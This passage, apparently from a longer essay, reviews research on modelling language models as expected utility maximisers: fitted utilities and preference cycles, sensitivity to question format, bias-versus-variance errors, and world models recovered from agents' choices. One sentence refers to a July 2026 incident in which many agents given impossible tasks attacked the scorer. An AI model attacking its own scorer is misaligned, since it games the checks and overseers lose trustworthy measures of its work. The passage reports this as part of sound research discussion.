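Researchers can avoid Shah's problem by deciding what the utility function may depend on before they look at the choices. If it may depend only on which item the agent ends up with and on its money, no utility function fits the money-pump choices. With 500 possible outcomes, there are 124,750 pairs, and a list of 500 utilities could easily fail to predict which outcome the agent chooses from each pair.

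### Fitting utilities to language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did roughly this with 18 open and 5 proprietary language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two outcomes at a time and told it to answer only "A" or "B" to indicate which it preferred. They asked each question several times and in both orders, and used a selection method to avoid asking about every pair.

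Because the answers varied, they gave each outcome a bell curve of utilities instead of a single number. If outcome $x$ has mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, and likewise for $y$, the gap between them relative to their spread is

$$z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

The probability that the model chooses $x$ over $y$ is then the area under a standard bell curve to the left of $z$. For example, if the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84 per cent of the time.

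These utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, since two of the eight ways to choose among three pairs are circular. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle was below 1 per cent.

This shows consistency, which doesn't require values. A program that always chose the alphabetically first description would have no cycles. Some of Mazeika and colleagues' other tests are more informative because they compare different kinds of question. Larger models' utilities for a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, were closer to the average utility of its outcomes than smaller models' utilities were. This also held when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves, for instance when comparing a Democratic victory in the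 2028 presidential election with victories by particular candidates.

In 20 small scenarios, larger models' valuations of intermediate states also more closely reflected the outcomes those states were likely to lead to. The pattern disappeared when the scenarios had unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely.

The utilities fitted less well when models answered freely. On questions such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 per cent of the time. That is probably well above chance, but the utilities leave many choices unexplained.

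One trend is away from the ideal. When Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and other amounts after delays of up to 60 months, larger models discounted the future more nearly hyperbolically, as people tend to. Suppose an agent divides the value of money by 1 + 0.1 × the number of months until it arrives. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in a year, which it values at only about $682. But it prefers $1,500 in six years to $1,000 in five, which it values at about $183 and $143 respectively. After five years, if it still discounts from the present, it will change its mind and take the $1,000. So it might pay to swap the $1,000 for the $1,500 and later pay to swap back. A discounter of this kind isn't a consistent maximiser over time, though Mazeika and colleagues stress instead that hyperbolic discounters give considerable weight to the distant future.

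### When "no preference" is an allowed answer

Mazeika and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o seemed to value about ten American lives as much as one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the form of the question contributed to this result. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on two scales. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale that included one.

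To test whether the utilities they measured were stable, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the wording and labels, and placed the questions inside long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini changed little. But these checks didn't include a neutral answer as an option.

The forced choices are still meaningful, because a hospital system with one ventilator and two patients can't answer "no preference", and its leanings could decide who is treated. But an expected utility maximiser that strictly preferred lives in one country would choose them on either scale. GPT-4o's answers are therefore evidence against treating the fitted utilities as stable values that determine its answers whatever the question.

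They also leave Thornley's distinction open, because "no preference" could mean indifference or a preferential gap. A researcher could test which it is by offering a choice between eleven lives in one country and ten in another, with "no preference" still allowed as an answer. An indifferent model would choose the eleven. Mazeika and colleagues count decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but an exactly indifferent agent also has complete preferences. A forced choice hides whether an agent is indifferent or has a preferential gap.

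Khan and colleagues found similar problems in five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They gave the models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and reversed the order of the answers, or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data. In another test, models compared pairs of job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express contrasting cultural values. Asking for reasons before the rating changed some results greatly, with a difference of 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1 for letters that contrasted long-term and short-term outlooks.

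The comparison of lives covered one model and one topic, and Khan and colleagues averaged ratings, whereas Mazeika and colleagues calculated exchange rates. Khan and colleagues also accept that models may have stable preferences in narrower circumstances. Their results limit how far we can generalise from one questionnaire, but they don't account for the low rate of cycles or the results on gambles.

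### Consistent and scattered errors

A maximiser with the wrong goal should go wrong in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether AI systems fail in this way by splitting their errors into bias and variance:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Hägele and colleagues define a system's "error-incoherence" as the share of its error that comes from variance rather than bias. Suppose a machine should put 500 millilitres in each bottle. If it always puts in 503, its average squared error is 9, all from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. If it alternates between 497 and 503, the error is again 9, but all from variance, so its error-incoherence is 1. If it alternates between 500 and 506, the error is 18, half from bias and half from variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

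Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. On tasks where models reasoned for longer or took more actions, a larger share of the error came from variance. Those tasks were also harder, so they divided each model's attempts at the same task into longer and shorter ones. The longer attempts were still more incoherent, even though the two groups were about equally successful.

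Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. As the networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

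A system can become more incoherent in this sense while becoming more reliable. If its squared bias falls from 6 to 1 and its variance from 4 to 3, its total error falls from 10 to 4, but its incoherence rises from 40 to 75 per cent. Averaging several attempts reduces incoherence. When Hägele and colleagues combined o4-mini's answers to science questions in groups of up to 32, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and the bias stayed the same. An agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo the first one.

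Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The first prediction is better supported than the second. Their measurements require tasks with a known right answer, and they believe that training had rewarded roughly the right thing on the tasks they used. A wrong goal is most likely where training rewards the wrong thing, and they worry that bias would come to dominate there. In the July 2026 break-in described earlier, many agents given impossible tasks attacked the scorer, which looks more like a shared bias than scattered error.

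They also argue that almost no dynamical systems act as optimisers of a fixed objective, so we shouldn't expect AI systems to do so without considerable effort. But AI companies do put considerable effort into training systems to achieve goals, and a trained network isn't a random draw from all possible systems.

### Recovering a model of the world from choices

An expected utility maximiser needs probabilities as well as utilities. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent of any design that is good enough at a wide range of goals must have learned the probabilities that govern its environment.

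Their agent acts to achieve a goal it is given, which can be a sequence of steps or a choice between two sequences. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent sees the current state, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent only has to succeed at least 1 − $\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent on goals of up to $n$ steps, and it doesn't have to satisfy any axioms of rationality.

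The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and observing its choices. Suppose pulling a lever opens a gate with probability 0.7. We tell the agent to choose at the start which result of 100 pulls will count as success, the gate opening at most 50 times or more than 50 times. A good agent chooses "more than 50". We then raise the threshold until it switches to "at most", which should happen near 70. We can estimate the probability from the threshold where it switches, even if we can't see inside the agent.

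If $P$ is the true probability of some result of an action and $\hat{P}$ is the estimate recovered from the agent, then

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P$ = 0.7 and $\delta$ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, and about 0.02 when it can handle 1,001. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it is competent at long enough goals. Rare events are an exception, because an imperfect agent can ignore them.

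Another exception is a myopic agent that cares only about the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that nothing about the probabilities can be recovered from such an agent's policy, even if the policy is optimal. If the agent wants the gate open now, it only has to know which lever is more likely to open it, not how likely each lever is to open it.

An experiment tested a version of the method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, so it didn't meet the theorem's conditions. The average error was still low, and as the agent learned to handle longer goals, the error shrank at the rate the theorem suggested.

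This is stronger evidence about an agent's knowledge than Savage's theorem provides. We could assign beliefs and utilities to an agent that acts at random, but that wouldn't show that it had learned anything. Richens and colleagues recover the true probabilities, but they don't show that the agent plans with a model, or that the model is a separate part of the agent. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would also "contain" a world model in their sense.

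Their environment also has no traps, since every state can be reached from every other, so the theorem doesn't cover the irreversible mistakes that worry AIXI Labs. The original proof requires an agent that sees everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes both requirements.

The theorem supports only half of the idealisation, because it implies that competent agents have accurate probabilities but assumes that someone else supplies their goals. An agent that pursued a different goal every day could therefore satisfy it. The theorem also doesn't cover how an agent would behave if nobody gave it a goal.

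### Where the idealisation is supported

Some programs, such as a route planner that compares average journey times, are expected utility maximisers because someone wrote them that way. For trained systems, the support for modelling them as expected utility maximisers depends on what we want to predict.

A utility function fitted to a large language model's choices predicts well which of two described outcomes the model will choose, as long as the question takes the form used in the fitting. It predicts less well what the model will say when it answers freely or may decline to choose. Anyone planning to let such a model allocate money or medical care should test it on those decisions, because its answers to a questionnaire may not match what it does when making them.

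Assuming that a system aims at the goal it was given is most reliable for predicting whether it will complete a task when the task is easy for it and it can compare several attempts before acting. On long and difficult tasks, we should expect its results to vary. If a system succeeds at many different long tasks, we can reasonably assume that it contains a lot of information about how its environment works, even if its designers never built in a model.

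There is much less support for assuming that a language model has one set of goals and will pursue them for years. The experiments on choices and errors used short questions and bounded tasks, and they tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now well behind the strongest systems. We also can't simply extend the trends to newer systems, because larger models made more consistent choices between outcomes, but their errors on hard tasks weren't reliably more coherent.
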